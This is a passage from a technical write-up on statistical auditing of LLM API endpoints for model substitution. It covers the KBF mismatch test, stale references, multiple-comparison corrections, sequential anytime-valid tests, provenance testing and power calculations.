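| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

The 6.9% is above the 5% target but within the 10% limit that Mei and colleagues set for real endpoints. The list of configurations can't cover everything a provider might do. When Mei and colleagues removed the five configurations with repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short replies, because that endpoint applies such a penalty. Another Qwen endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, even though the list included a default system prompt.

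A broad null hypothesis also reduces power. Without the temperature adjustment in step 2, the threshold had to cover every temperature on the list, and the detection rate fell to zero in three of the four rows. Model Equality Testing, with the same kind of worst-case threshold, detected none of the 10% substitutions on short replies.

A KBF auditor could do something similar by running the self-test under several plausible configurations and using the highest null bound. This needs no correction for the number of configurations. The bound for whichever configuration the honest reseller uses is too low at most 1% of the time, and the highest bound is at least as high, so the 6% limit still holds. With the lowest bound, the limit might not hold.

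Suppose Sonnet had three mismatches in 224 at temperature zero and nine with a customer-support prompt at temperature 0.7. The null bound would rise from 4.4% to 8.2% and the critical count from 16 to 26. Power against a suspect with a true mismatch rate of 10% would fall from 94% to about 24%. A budget model that mismatches on 70% of probes would still have almost no chance of passing. The auditor should therefore include only the settings a reseller is likely to use.

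### References that go out of date

Providers update their models and servers, often without notice, so a recorded reference may not describe the same endpoint six months later. Fang and colleagues first recorded all 16 models on 15 March 2026 and retested them several times until 18 May. Through week 7, KBF matched all 16 to their original references.

In week 9 KBF rejected two endpoints. Qwen3.5-397B's self-mismatch rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8% (p = 0.023), and the same shift appeared on the developer's official endpoint. LLaMA-4-Scout was a borderline case (p = 0.046). On day 179 Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints once each. KBF accepted ten and rejected GLM-5, which showed the rise from 4.2% to 16.5% described earlier (p < 10⁻⁹).

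The paper's summary of these tests gives the results for week 7 and day 179 but omits the week-9 rejections. The retests suggest that a probe set usually lasts for weeks and sometimes for months, and that the auditor can't know in advance which endpoint will change. An honest reseller of GLM-5 would have failed a September audit against the March answers because its supplier's update would have changed its answers too.

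The remedy is to query the reference again on the day of the audit. This costs little; among the original 16 models, the most expensive audit cost $0.24 at March prices. If the reference still agrees with its recorded answers, the old null bound still holds. If it doesn't, recording new answers and running a new self-test is better than recomputing the bound from the new run. For GLM-5, recomputing would raise the bound to about 21%, and many probes would be measuring agreement with answers the model no longer gives.

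Tian found weak evidence that a gap of even a few days between collecting the two sets of replies can affect the test. The test ranks a suspect's reply among several replies that the official model gives to the same conversation. When Tian collected the official replies two to four days after the suspect's, the test rejected three of 24 honest Claude Sonnet sessions at a 5% significance level. With replies collected at the same time, the rejection rate across two models was 5.6%. Tian attributes the higher rate to the delay, but three or more rejections in 24 would happen by chance about 12% of the time, and the two runs also used different reasoning settings. The result is a reason to collect both sets of replies at the same time, but it doesn't prove that official replies become outdated as references within days.

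### References from a fresh conversation

The self-test and the audit may also differ in conversation history. A customer's endpoint often answers at the end of a long exchange, while the auditor usually records the reference at the start of a new one.

To measure how much this matters, Tian treated each of nine models in turn as the advertised one and set each threshold so that about 5% of honest fresh conversations would fail. Probes that ask for random numbers flagged an honest Gemma in every long conversation, MiniMax in 53% and Claude Sonnet in 28%. When asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. With references from fresh conversations, Model Equality Testing rejected all nine honest models in at least 55% of repetitions.

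Factual probes drifted less. Tian's reduced version of KBF asked 50 questions in each long conversation, with 80 honest conversations per model:

| Honest long conversations flagged | Gemma | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from fresh conversations | 25% | 11% |
| KBF's own rule | 0% | 5% |

KBF's rule did better largely because its cut-off was higher. Tian's version had a null bound of 26% for Gemma, so it needed about 19 mismatches in 50 to reject. Honest models mismatched on 19% to 27% of probes in long conversations, or about 10 to 14 of the 50. The substitutes averaged between 38% and 61%, so the rule still caught nearly all of them. With a cut-off that high, it could have missed a substitute closer to the reference.

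If an auditor can query the official model, it is sounder to run the self-test at the end of conversations similar to the ones under audit. Tian tried this with the random-number probes, which had flagged every honest Gemma conversation. With thresholds set on the honest model's answers in similar conversations, the probes still detected 89% to 100% of the sessions with a substitute model.

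## False positives across many comparisons

A market survey that tests dozens of endpoints is more likely to produce a false positive than a customer's audit of one. Fang and colleagues used KBF to audit 28 endpoints at six resellers. If all 28 were honest and each test had a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, the survey would produce 1.4 false flags on average. If the tests were also independent, the probability of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%.

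KBF's actual false-positive rate is usually far below 5%, but this isn't guaranteed, so an auditor who wants to name resellers needs a limit on false positives across the whole survey.

KBF flagged seven of the 28 endpoints, each tested at the 5% level without correction for multiple comparisons. Seven or more false flags among 28 independent 5% tests would happen about once in 2,700 surveys, so chance is a poor explanation for all seven flags. It could still explain one or two.

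### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction limits it by dividing alpha, the significance threshold, by the number of tests. With 28 tests and an alpha of 0.05, a result is significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. Each test of two models that behave the same then has at most about a 0.18% chance of a false positive, so the chance of any false positive across all 28 tests is at most 5%.

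Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave a better method with the same guarantee:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off, and flag only the endpoints before it.

The later cut-offs can be looser without raising the chance of a false flag above α, however many endpoints are honest. If h endpoints are honest, at least h tests remain when the procedure reaches the first honest one, including that one, so the cut-off is at most α/h. A false flag therefore requires some honest endpoint to have a p-value of α/h or less, which has probability at most h × α/h = α. Holm's method flags everything that Bonferroni's flags and sometimes more, and Aickin and Gensler (1996) call it uniformly better in *Adjusting for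 multiple testing when reporting research results*.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the flags, counted as zero when there are no flags. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a method for controlling it in 1995. The auditor chooses a target rate q, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth smallest with k × q/m. The auditor then finds the largest p-value at or below its cut-off, and flags that endpoint and every endpoint with a smaller p-value. The cut-offs rise faster than Holm's, so the method finds more real differences but allows some false flags.

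Holm suits an auditor who plans to accuse a reseller publicly, since even one false accusation does harm. If the auditor is screening a market to decide where to look next, Benjamini–Hochberg is a better fit.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used Benjamini–Hochberg for this kind of screening. They compared models before and after a modification. For each group of related prompts, one language model described how the two versions differed, and another used the description to try to tell their new answers apart. They used a statistical test to check whether the second model succeeded. With q = 0.05, an average of 108 of 135 descriptions passed for a model retrained on another model's reasoning, and none of 135 passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. If all 135 descriptions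 had been worthless, about seven would have passed an uncorrected 5% test.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by screening with Benjamini–Hochberg and then auditing the flagged endpoints again with new probes and a new self-test. In the second round, the auditor needs to correct only for the endpoints being retested, because that round's answers were not used to choose them.

### Seven flags in a field audit

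Fang and colleagues publish mismatch rates for all 28 endpoints, so we can recalculate the p-values. For the table, we assume that every probe in the original sets gave a valid answer. The p-values are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

| Rank | Endpoint | Mismatch rate | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on Platforms 1 and 5; GLM-4.7 on Platform 2 | 13.4% to 47.9% | Below 0.000001 | 0.0018 to 0.0021 | 0.0018 to 0.0089 |
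| 6 | Opus 4.6 on Platform 11 | 9.0% | 0.006 | 0.0022 | 0.0107 |
| 7 | Opus 4.6 on Platform 2 | 8.2% | 0.04 | 0.0023 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 on Platform 1 | 8.3% | 0.07 | 0.0024 | 0.0143 |

Five of the seven flags remain after the Holm correction, and six remain after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Fang and colleagues mark the two weakest flags as near the decision threshold but include them in the total of seven.

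The correction changes how strong the evidence is, but it can't show whether an endpoint served only the advertised model. An Opus endpoint with a 9.0% mismatch rate might send a small share of requests to another model, or it might serve the real Opus with different software. Fang and colleagues describe KBF as a triage tool and recommend repeating audits with fresh, private probes. They measured the high-mismatch Claude endpoints on Platforms 1 and 5 in three rounds and the rest once. A second round would have been more useful for the two borderline endpoints.

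The verdict on Platform 11 also depends on which tests count as the family. If the family were only the three endpoints surveyed there, Holm's first cut-off would be 0.017, and the Opus flag would remain. An auditor who chose the family after seeing the p-values could usually find one that gave the desired answer.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, tested whether 12 models reject physically impossible engineering designs. To limit false positives, they applied the Holm correction separately within each declared family of tests. One family had 40 paired comparisons, 28 of them chosen before the main data collection. They report the correction for all 40 and for the 28 planned comparisons alone, so readers can see whether the later additions change the results.

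Across all 11 resellers that Fang and colleagues audited, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, and ten of those 12 were sold as Claude models. Seven resellers offered both Claude models in a cheaper and a more expensive tier. For Opus, KBF flagged five of the seven cheaper tiers and one of the seven more expensive ones. This difference is not decisive, because a sign test comparing the two tiers' flags at each reseller gives a one-sided p-value between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on which reseller had the flagged expensive tier. The mismatch rates are more informative than the flags, averaging about 16% in the cheaper tiers and 5% to 8% in the more expensive ones.

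### Audits that share a null bound

Six of the 28 audits compared an endpoint with the same Sonnet reference, so all six used the same null bound. If Sonnet's self-test happened to produce too few mismatches, the critical count would be too low for all six resellers.

Suppose Sonnet's true self-mismatch rate is 3% and the endpoints of six honest resellers have the same rate. A self-test on 224 probes would produce about seven mismatches, which sets the critical count at 23, and an honest endpoint would almost never reach it. About one self-test in 900 would produce no mismatches. The critical count would then be nine, and each honest endpoint would reach it 23% of the time, so the probability of at least one false flag among the six would be about 80%. False flags are therefore rare under this rule but tend to occur in groups.

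When Fang and colleagues compared 16 models in all pairs, each reference set the null bound for 16 audits. Each bound has up to a 1% chance of being too low. If the self-tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 16 bounds is too low can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. This is not the chance of a false flag, because most failed bounds are only slightly too low, and an honest endpoint must still reach the critical count to be flagged.

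Bonferroni and Holm remain valid however the tests depend on each other, because their proofs only add probabilities. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, and later work extended it to some forms of positive dependence. Audits with a shared bound tend to err in the same direction, which is the more favorable kind of dependence, but nobody has published a proof that the result holds for KBF. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published a version that holds under any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.9 for 28 tests. In the field audit, it keeps the same five flags as Holm.

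*The MULTTEST Procedure*, part of the SAS statistics software documentation, notes that resampling methods tend to be less conservative because they account for correlations between tests. These methods would need the individual answers from each audit, not just the mismatch rates.

However, all these corrections assume valid p-values, and a KBF p-value leaves out the 1% risk that the null bound is too low. Lowering alpha does not reduce that risk. With Holm at 5% and six references, the family-wise error rate is guaranteed only to be at most 5% plus six times 1%, or 11%.

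The auditor can fix this by dividing the 1% among the references. With six references, each null bound needs a confidence level of about 99.83%, and the total limit returns to 6%. For Opus, this raises the null bound from 6.4% to 7.0% and the p-value for Platform 11 from 0.006 to about 0.03. Benjamini–Hochberg then keeps only five flags as well. The five strong flags pass easily either way, so they don't depend on the choice of method.

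### When a test cannot reach the cut-off

The number of mismatches is a whole number, so an audit can produce only a limited set of p-values. The smallest is p0ⁿ, which occurs when all n probes mismatch. If the probe set is very small, p0ⁿ can be above the corrected cut-off, and the audit then can't flag the endpoint, whatever answers the endpoint gives.

| Probes, none mismatching in the self-test | Null bound | Smallest possible p-value |
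|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 0.079 |
| 6 | 54% | 0.024 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.006 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.0013 |

With five probes, KBF cannot reject the null hypothesis, even in a single test. With six or seven, it can, but not after a Bonferroni correction for 28 tests.

Robert Tarone pointed out in 1990 that a test whose p-value can't reach the cut-off can't produce a false positive, so it shouldn't count toward the correction. For each whole number K, Tarone's method counts the tests whose smallest possible p-value is at or below α/K. It then takes the smallest K for which this count is no greater than K, and applies the cut-off α/K to those tests. At most K tests can produce a false positive, each with probability at most α/K, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below α.

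Suppose an auditor runs 20 quick checks with six probes each and eight full audits with hundreds of probes. Bonferroni would use a cut-off of 0.0018 for all 28 tests. Tarone's method uses K = 8, which gives a cut-off of 0.00625, because only the eight full audits can produce a p-value that low. This is the same cut-off Bonferroni would give for the full audits alone. The auditor must calculate the smallest possible p-values before counting the suspects' mismatches, so that the choice of K can't depend on the results.

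Tarone's method uses only the smallest p-value each test can produce. Zhu and Guo (2017) modified three standard corrections to use all the possible p-values and their probabilities. Their versions of Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate however the tests depend on each other, and have more power than Tarone-type methods. Their version of Hochberg's procedure is guaranteed to control the error rate only in special settings.

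Discreteness would not change the field audit's results. Each of its probe sets had more than 200 probes, so the smallest possible p-values were far below any cut-off. It matters more for quick checks and for two-sample tests with few total mismatches.

### How well is the false-positive rate known?

The exact bound for a mismatch rate also works for a method's false-positive rate if you count honest audits instead of probes. KBF produced no false positives in the 16 honest trials of the main experiment, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or 17%. Adding the 28 retests from September lowers the bound to the 6.6% given earlier, but 15 models appear in both sets, so the 44 trials probably weren't fully independent.

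The same calculation shows how little a comparison between methods can prove with 16 trials:

| Method | False positives | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| GateScope | 0 of 12 | 22% |
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| ZeroPrint | 1 of 16 | 26% |

GateScope uses a classifier to identify which model wrote each reply. Fang and colleagues tested it on 12 of the models. One false positive is too few to distinguish the last two methods from KBF. LLMmap's five false positives are more informative, since the 95% lower bound on its false positive rate is 13%.

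To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 5%, an auditor needs 59 independent honest trials without a false positive, or 299 to show that it is below 1%. Trials in unusual configurations don't replace trials of different models. KBF's two false positives in 80 trials under varied instructions give an upper bound of 7.7%, but both came from GLM-4.7-Flash. The rate might be much higher than that for customers auditing GLM-4.7-Flash and much lower for those auditing other models.

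The same caution applies to detection rates. KBF detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions, which would give a lower bound of 98% on the detection rate if the audits were independent. But the audits shared 16 probe sets and 16 null bounds, so an unlucky self-test for one reference could have weakened the audits of many substitutes.

### Auditing one endpoint again and again

A reseller could pass an audit in January and switch models in February, so a careful customer will want to repeat the audit. If each audit has an independent 5% false-positive rate, an honest endpoint has a 46% chance of at least one false flag in 12 monthly audits and a 93% chance in 52 weekly ones. Audits that reuse the same probes and null bound are partly dependent, which lowers these figures but leaves them above 5%.

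The two week-9 rejections had p-values of 0.023 and 0.046. Neither would remain significant under Holm's correction for the 16 models tested, which has a first cut-off of 0.0031. The evidence against Qwen3.5-397B therefore comes mostly from the matching shift at the developer's official endpoint, while GLM-5's later rejection is strong enough without such support.

Stopping early causes a similar error within a single audit. Suppose an auditor computes a p-value after every request and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. A high enough count at any check fails the endpoint, while a low count only lets the audit continue, so each extra check adds a chance of a false positive. For normally distributed data tested at a two-sided 5% level, five equally spaced checks raise the false-positive rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid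 guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an auditor who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

If the auditor fixes the number of looks in advance, the simplest remedy is to divide alpha among them. Testing at 1% on each of five looks keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method for clinical trials accounts for the data shared by successive looks, and allows about 1.6% at each of the five.

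### Tests that allow stopping at any time

An *anytime-valid* test lets the auditor look after every answer and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. Zhou and colleagues explain such tests as bets against the null hypothesis. The simplest version compares two mismatch rates, the null bound p0 and a higher rate p1 that the auditor chooses in advance. After k mismatches in n answers, the auditor calculates

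E = (p1/p0)ᵏ × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

E is like the money of a gambler who started with $1. Each mismatch multiplies it by p1/p0, and each match multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0). If the true mismatch rate is p0, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. At lower rates, the gambler loses on average. *Ville's inequality* limits the probability that the money in such a game ever reaches 1/α to at most α. The auditor can therefore reject as soon as E reaches 20, with a false-positive probability of at most 5% over the entire audit.

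For Sonnet's null bound of 4.41% and a p1 of 10%, each mismatch multiplies E by 2.27 and each match by 0.94. Four mismatches in a row are enough to reject. A substitute that mismatches on half the probes needs about nine answers on average, compared with 224 for the full audit. But if the sequential test runs through all 224 answers, it needs 19 mismatches to reject, while the ordinary test needs 16. With a p1 of 20%, the sequential test detects very different models sooner, but if a suspect's true mismatch rate is 10%, E tends to shrink slowly in the long run.

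The 1% risk that the null bound is too low remains, but it counts only once because repeated looks at one endpoint share the same bound. The total false positive risk is therefore at most 6%, however often the auditor looks.

The gambler's argument holds only if, given all the answers so far, the chance that the next answer is a mismatch is at most p0. Sending the same probes again at temperature zero would violate this condition, because a probe that mismatched yesterday will probably mismatch today. Sending the least stable probes first would also violate it. An auditor therefore needs new probes for each round and should send them in random order.

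Random order doesn't remove the dependence among answers that share a request. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models that read images understand stock-price charts, has a similar problem with questions drawn from the same episode of price history. It treats each episode as one bet because only the episodes are independent. A KBF auditor could likewise place one bet per request.

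Two recent audits of model substitution use this approach. *SLICE* (2026) asks an endpoint for random digits and estimates the share of queries that go to a cheaper model. Its two models rarely give the same reply, so a single answer is strong evidence of which one produced it. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) chooses each prompt based on how successful earlier bets were. It audits an endpoint advertised as a small Qwen model stored at 8 bits per weight, and the substitutes are the same model at 4 and 3 bits and a smaller Qwen model. At each step, the auditor compares the endpoint's reply with eight replies from a local copy of the advertised model. The three versions of the test that learned how to bet during the audit rejected the null hypothesis in every run, after 78 to 130 queries. Versions trained beforehand to recognize the 4-bit substitute started with the wrong guess when the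 endpoint served one of the other substitutes.

### Testing for too much agreement

Some auditors want to know whether one model descends from another, for example when a company fine-tunes a licensed model and claims to have built its own. They look for unusually high agreement instead of too many mismatches. Retesting the original model doesn't provide a suitable null rate, because unrelated models also agree on many prompts.

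Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, get their baseline from *control models*, which are similar to the suspected parent but unrelated to the model under test (the child). They send random short texts to all the models and compare only the next token each one gives. Let μ be the share of prompts on which the suspected parent and the child agree, and μᵢ the share on which control model i and the child agree. For each control, the null hypothesis is μ ≤ μᵢ and the alternative is μ > μᵢ. They compute a p-value for each comparison with a normal-approximation test, apply the Holm correction at 5%, and report a parent only if they reject every null hypothesis.

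That last requirement makes Holm's correction unnecessary. If the claim that the suspected parent agrees more than every control is false, at least one control agrees at least as much as the parent. The tester can make the false claim only if the test against that control rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing each control at 5% is therefore enough, and Holm's stricter cut-offs can only make the tester miss more real parents.

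A second version, which has no suspected parent, picks the model that agrees most with the child and tests it against all the others. Holm's correction doesn't account for this selection, because it compares the largest p-value with the full 5%. If two candidate parents agree equally with the child, either could beat the other by chance, so the probability of a false claim could approach 10%.

Nikolić and colleagues ran this second version on two collections of public models. BENCH-A has models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, including ten pretrained models that could be parents. BENCH-B has 531 smaller models, including 57 possible parents. *Precision* is the share of reported parents that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real parent–child pairs that the tester finds.

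| Prompts | BENCH-A precision | BENCH-A recall | BENCH-B precision | BENCH-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts raised recall, as expected, but lowered precision. Nikolić and colleagues explain that larger samples also make it possible to detect weaker similarities between models that aren't parent and child. Because these similarities are real, a stricter correction for chance would remove them only by also discarding weak evidence of true parentage. Precision was close to 100% when the auditor named a suspected parent in advance, since a false claim then requires the tester to pick that particular model by mistake.

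The choice of controls mattered even more. Nikolić and colleagues normally used all the pretrained models in a collection as controls. When they used only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on BENCH-A and below 10% on BENCH-B, which includes specialized medical and coding models. Two coding models may agree with each other far more than with four general models, even if neither descends from the other. An auditor therefore needs controls from the same field as the suspected parent.

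## What a small probe set can and cannot detect

Every rule that protects honest resellers also lets some substitute models pass, and more of them pass when the auditor has few probes. Before sending any prompts, the auditor can calculate how many substitutes would pass.

The calculation has two steps. First, the auditor finds the critical count c, the smallest count that a suspect with a mismatch rate of exactly p0 would reach less than 5% of the time. Next, the auditor picks a higher rate p₁ that a substitute might have, and adds up the probabilities of every count from c to n at that rate:

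Power = Σⱼ₌cⁿ C(n, j) × p₁ʲ × (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The R function described in R Documentation's *powerOnePropExact* returns the critical count, the actual false-positive rate and the power. Its default significance level is 2.5%, so a KBF auditor has to change it to 5%.

If the reference repeats all its answers on 20 probes, the null bound is 20.6%. The critical count is eight, as in the first 20-probe example, so the power is again 0.23 against a true mismatch rate of 30% and 0.87 against 50%. Against 40% it is 0.58, so a substitute with that mismatch rate would pass about two audits in five.

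### Why an extra probe can reduce power

More probes give more power in the long run, but adding a single probe can reduce it. With a null rate of 20% and 21 probes, the critical count is eight. With 22 probes, an honest endpoint would reach eight mismatches 5.6% of the time, which is too often, so the critical count rises to nine. Power against a substitute with a 40% mismatch rate then drops from 0.65 to 0.55. The actual false-positive rate also drops, from 4.3% to 2.0%, which is stricter than the auditor required.

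A graph of power against the number of probes therefore has a sawtooth shape, like the graph of coverage. SAS gives an example in which an airline wants to show that a new schedule has cut late arrivals from 30% to 20%. The power is 0.804 with 119 flights but 0.762 with 122, and it stays above 0.8 only from 130 flights onward. An auditor who can choose the number of probes should check a few neighboring values and pick one just before a drop. The auditor has to make this choice before the audit, because dropping a probe after seeing the suspect's answer would invalidate the test.

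### The best case: a perfect self-test

A small probe set makes differences between models harder to detect for two reasons. The self-test is short, so the null bound is high, and the audit is short, so the suspect's mismatch count is noisy. The next table shows the combined effect when the self-test has no mismatches and the audit uses the same number of probes.

| Probes | Critical count | Share of probes | Power at a true rate of 10% | True rate detected with 80% power |
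|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 40% | Below 0.01 | 47% |
| 50 | 9 | 18% | 0.06 | 22% |
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 0.68 | 11% |
| 200 | 9 | 4.5% | Above 0.99 | 5.6% |
| 500 | 9 | 1.8% | Above 0.99 | 2.3% |

With 30 or more probes, the critical count is always nine mismatches. After a perfect self-test, the null bound is about 4.6/n, so a model at the bound would average about 4.6 mismatches in an audit of n probes and would produce nine or more just under 5% of the time. A larger set gives a substitute model more chances to produce those nine mismatches.

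Twenty probes are enough to catch a crude substitution. Flagship references disagreed with GPT-4.1-nano on at least 72% of their probes, and the 20-probe audit almost never misses a mismatch rate that high. Substitutions between closely related models are much harder to detect. When Opus 4.6 was served as Sonnet 4.6, it must have mismatched on between 7.1% and 8.3% of Sonnet's probes, because KBF's rule detected it and a fixed margin of seven points did not. At a mismatch rate of 8%, the auditor would need about 140 probes for 80% power, even after a perfect self-test.

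In most self-tests, the reference mismatches on some probes. If its mismatch rate is 5%, the critical count is 19 for a set of 100 probes, 28 for 200 and 50 for 500. Audits of these sizes detect mismatch rates of 22%, 16% and 11%, respectively, with 80% power.

### The 13 substitutions that KBF missed

All 13 substitutions that KBF missed in the main experiment were upgrades to a more expensive model. Fang and colleagues trace them to three reference models, each with at most 115 probes and a null bound of at least 10.7%: GPT-4.1-nano (ten misses), Qwen3.5-9B (two) and Qwen3.5-27B (one).

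GPT-4.1-nano was the reference in only 11 such upgrades, so KBF missed nearly all of them. The critical count was 24 of 109 probes, or 22%, and the flagship models mismatched on only 17% to 21%. The critical count was this high because the short self-test left the self-mismatch rate uncertain. If the auditor had known the rate was exactly 7.3%, the critical count would have been 14, and every flagship would have exceeded it.

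The same pairs are easy to tell apart when the models swap roles. Qwen3.5-27B mismatched on 46% of the probes written for its larger relative, Qwen3.5-397B. When the larger model answered the smaller one's probes, it mismatched on only 15%, or about 17 of 115, which is below the critical count of 19.

Fang and colleagues explain that a probe set covers facts near the edge of the reference model's knowledge. A model weaker than the reference fails on many of the facts the reference recalls, while a stronger model knows many of them and so gives the same answers. The probes that still distinguish a stronger model are probably those the reference consistently gets wrong, and these may be a small part of the set.

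Missing an upgrade does a customer little financial harm, but it matters to a researcher who needs results from one particular small model.

More probes would help. Against a flagship with a true mismatch rate of 20%, the audit for GPT-4.1-nano has a power of about 0.33. With 200 probes and about the same self-mismatch rate, this would rise to about 0.83. But larger sets can also be less stable. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues collected new sets for all three references:

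| Reference | Probes, March | Null bound, March | Probes, September | Null bound, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 109 | 15.3% | 248 | 15.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 105 | 10.7% | 240 | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 115 | 11.0% | 149 | 13.1% |

GPT-4.1-nano's probe set more than doubled in size, but its self-mismatch rate rose from 7.3% to 10.1%, so the null bound didn't improve. The critical share still fell from 22% to about 20% because the audit was longer. The September experiment didn't include substitutions, so it is unknown whether the new sets would have detected the upgrades.

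### What the filters are worth

Fang and colleagues measured how much KBF's two filters contribute to power. They collected answers from four models, then ran 100 simulated audits for each pair, each with a different random selection of 200 probes. They repeated this without the stability filter and without the contrast filter.

| Reference | Served model | Filter removed | Detected with both filters (of 100) | Detected without it (of 100) |
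|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Stability | 99 | 49 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Stability | 95 | 87 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Contrast | 95 | 38 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Contrast | 95 | 52 |

Without the stability filter, the reference's repeated answers to the same prompt differ more often, so the null bound and the critical count rise. Removing the contrast filter lets in more facts that many models know, so the substitute produces fewer mismatches. No audit in any version rejected the reference itself.

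The 100 audits for a pair draw on the same stored answers, so they overlap heavily. They show how much the result depends on which probes the auditor uses, but they reveal little about how it would vary with new answers from the models.

Filtering probes with a poor contrast model can work worse than not filtering them. When Fang and colleagues screened with Llama-3.1-8B, they kept only 151 to 197 probes per reference and never detected GPT-5.4 served as Sonnet in ten selections. With Qwen3.5-9B or Phi-4, they detected it in all ten. With no contrast filter and up to 400 probes, they detected it in seven, which suggests that using more probes can partly make up for poorer selection. However, this experiment used different settings from the 200-probe audits.

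Which prompts are better also depends on what the auditor wants to detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which a model's two leading next tokens are nearly tied, so that a tiny change to the model can alter the answer. This method detects changes about as well as methods with access to more than the model's text, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. Such prompts suit an auditor who wants to know about every change behind an endpoint. They would be a poor choice for KBF's purpose, because an honest reseller's different hardware could also change the answers.

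### Ways to gain power

Suppose the reference has five mismatches in a self-test of 100 probes, and a substitute has a true mismatch rate of 15%. KBF's rule gives a null bound of 12.6% and would detect this substitute only 16% of the time. The table compares ways to raise that detection rate, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Critical count | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 100 | 0.16 |
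| Significance level of 10% instead of 5% | 18 of 100 | 0.24 |
| Null bound at 95% confidence instead of 99% | 16 of 100 | 0.43 |
| Three self-tests with 15 mismatches in 300 answers | 15 of 100 | 0.54 |
| 200 probes in both the self-test and the audit | 28 of 200 | 0.68 |
| Probes on which the substitute mismatches 25% of the time | 19 of 100 | 0.94 |

Loosening the error levels requires no extra queries, but the test then wrongly flags more honest resellers. Raising the significance level to 10% raises the limit on false positives from 6% to about 11%. Lowering the confidence of the null bound to 95% raises that limit to just under 10% and increases power much more. An auditor willing to accept more false positives should therefore relax the null bound first.

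Extra self-tests are an easy improvement because they need only the official endpoint, and the same null bound applies to every suspect. The auditor should spread them over several days so that they don't all reflect the same server conditions. But a lower null bound makes the test more likely to flag an honest reseller whose hardware produces slightly more mismatches than the provider's.

More probes help at both stages, and for a flagship reference they are cheap to find. In a cost trial in May 2026, Fang and colleagues collected 664 probes for Sonnet 4.6 for $2.17. But the gain depends on the substitute. In *API-TAIL*, when one request in ten went to the previous release of the advertised model, doubling the audit from 200 to 400 requests raised power from 0.33 to 0.62 on short replies and from 0.69 to 0.93 on longer ones. When that previous release came from its developer's own platform,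 power on long replies never exceeded 0.07, regardless of the number of requests or the share sent to the substitute.

Better probes produce the largest gain in the table, but the auditor can't get a set with a 25% mismatch rate on demand. The auditor can, however, query the likely substitutes through their official endpoints before the audit and measure how often they mismatch. This gives a realistic value of p₁ for the power calculation.

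### Choosing the number of probes in advance

For a first estimate of the number of probes, the auditor can use a normal approximation:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p0)]²

The constants are for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, show that the estimate can be several trials too low. The formula gives 61 trials for distinguishing a rate of 45% from a null rate of 30%, but the exact test needs 67. They recommend increasing n from a small value until the exact power reaches the target. Clinical researchers have the same problem when they test whether enough patients respond to a drug. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, published exact tables because designs based on the normal curve can give anomalous results.

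In KBF, the null bound p0 falls as the self-test grows. For each candidate n, the auditor therefore has to estimate the number of self-mismatches, compute p0 from that estimate, and then calculate the power.

Power is sensitive to p₁. In the airline example from SAS, 119 flights give a power of about 0.80 if the new rate of late arrivals is 20%, about 0.92 if it is 18%, and only 0.62 if it is 22%. A sensible auditor therefore plans for a substitute model that behaves somewhat more like the reference than the one measured.

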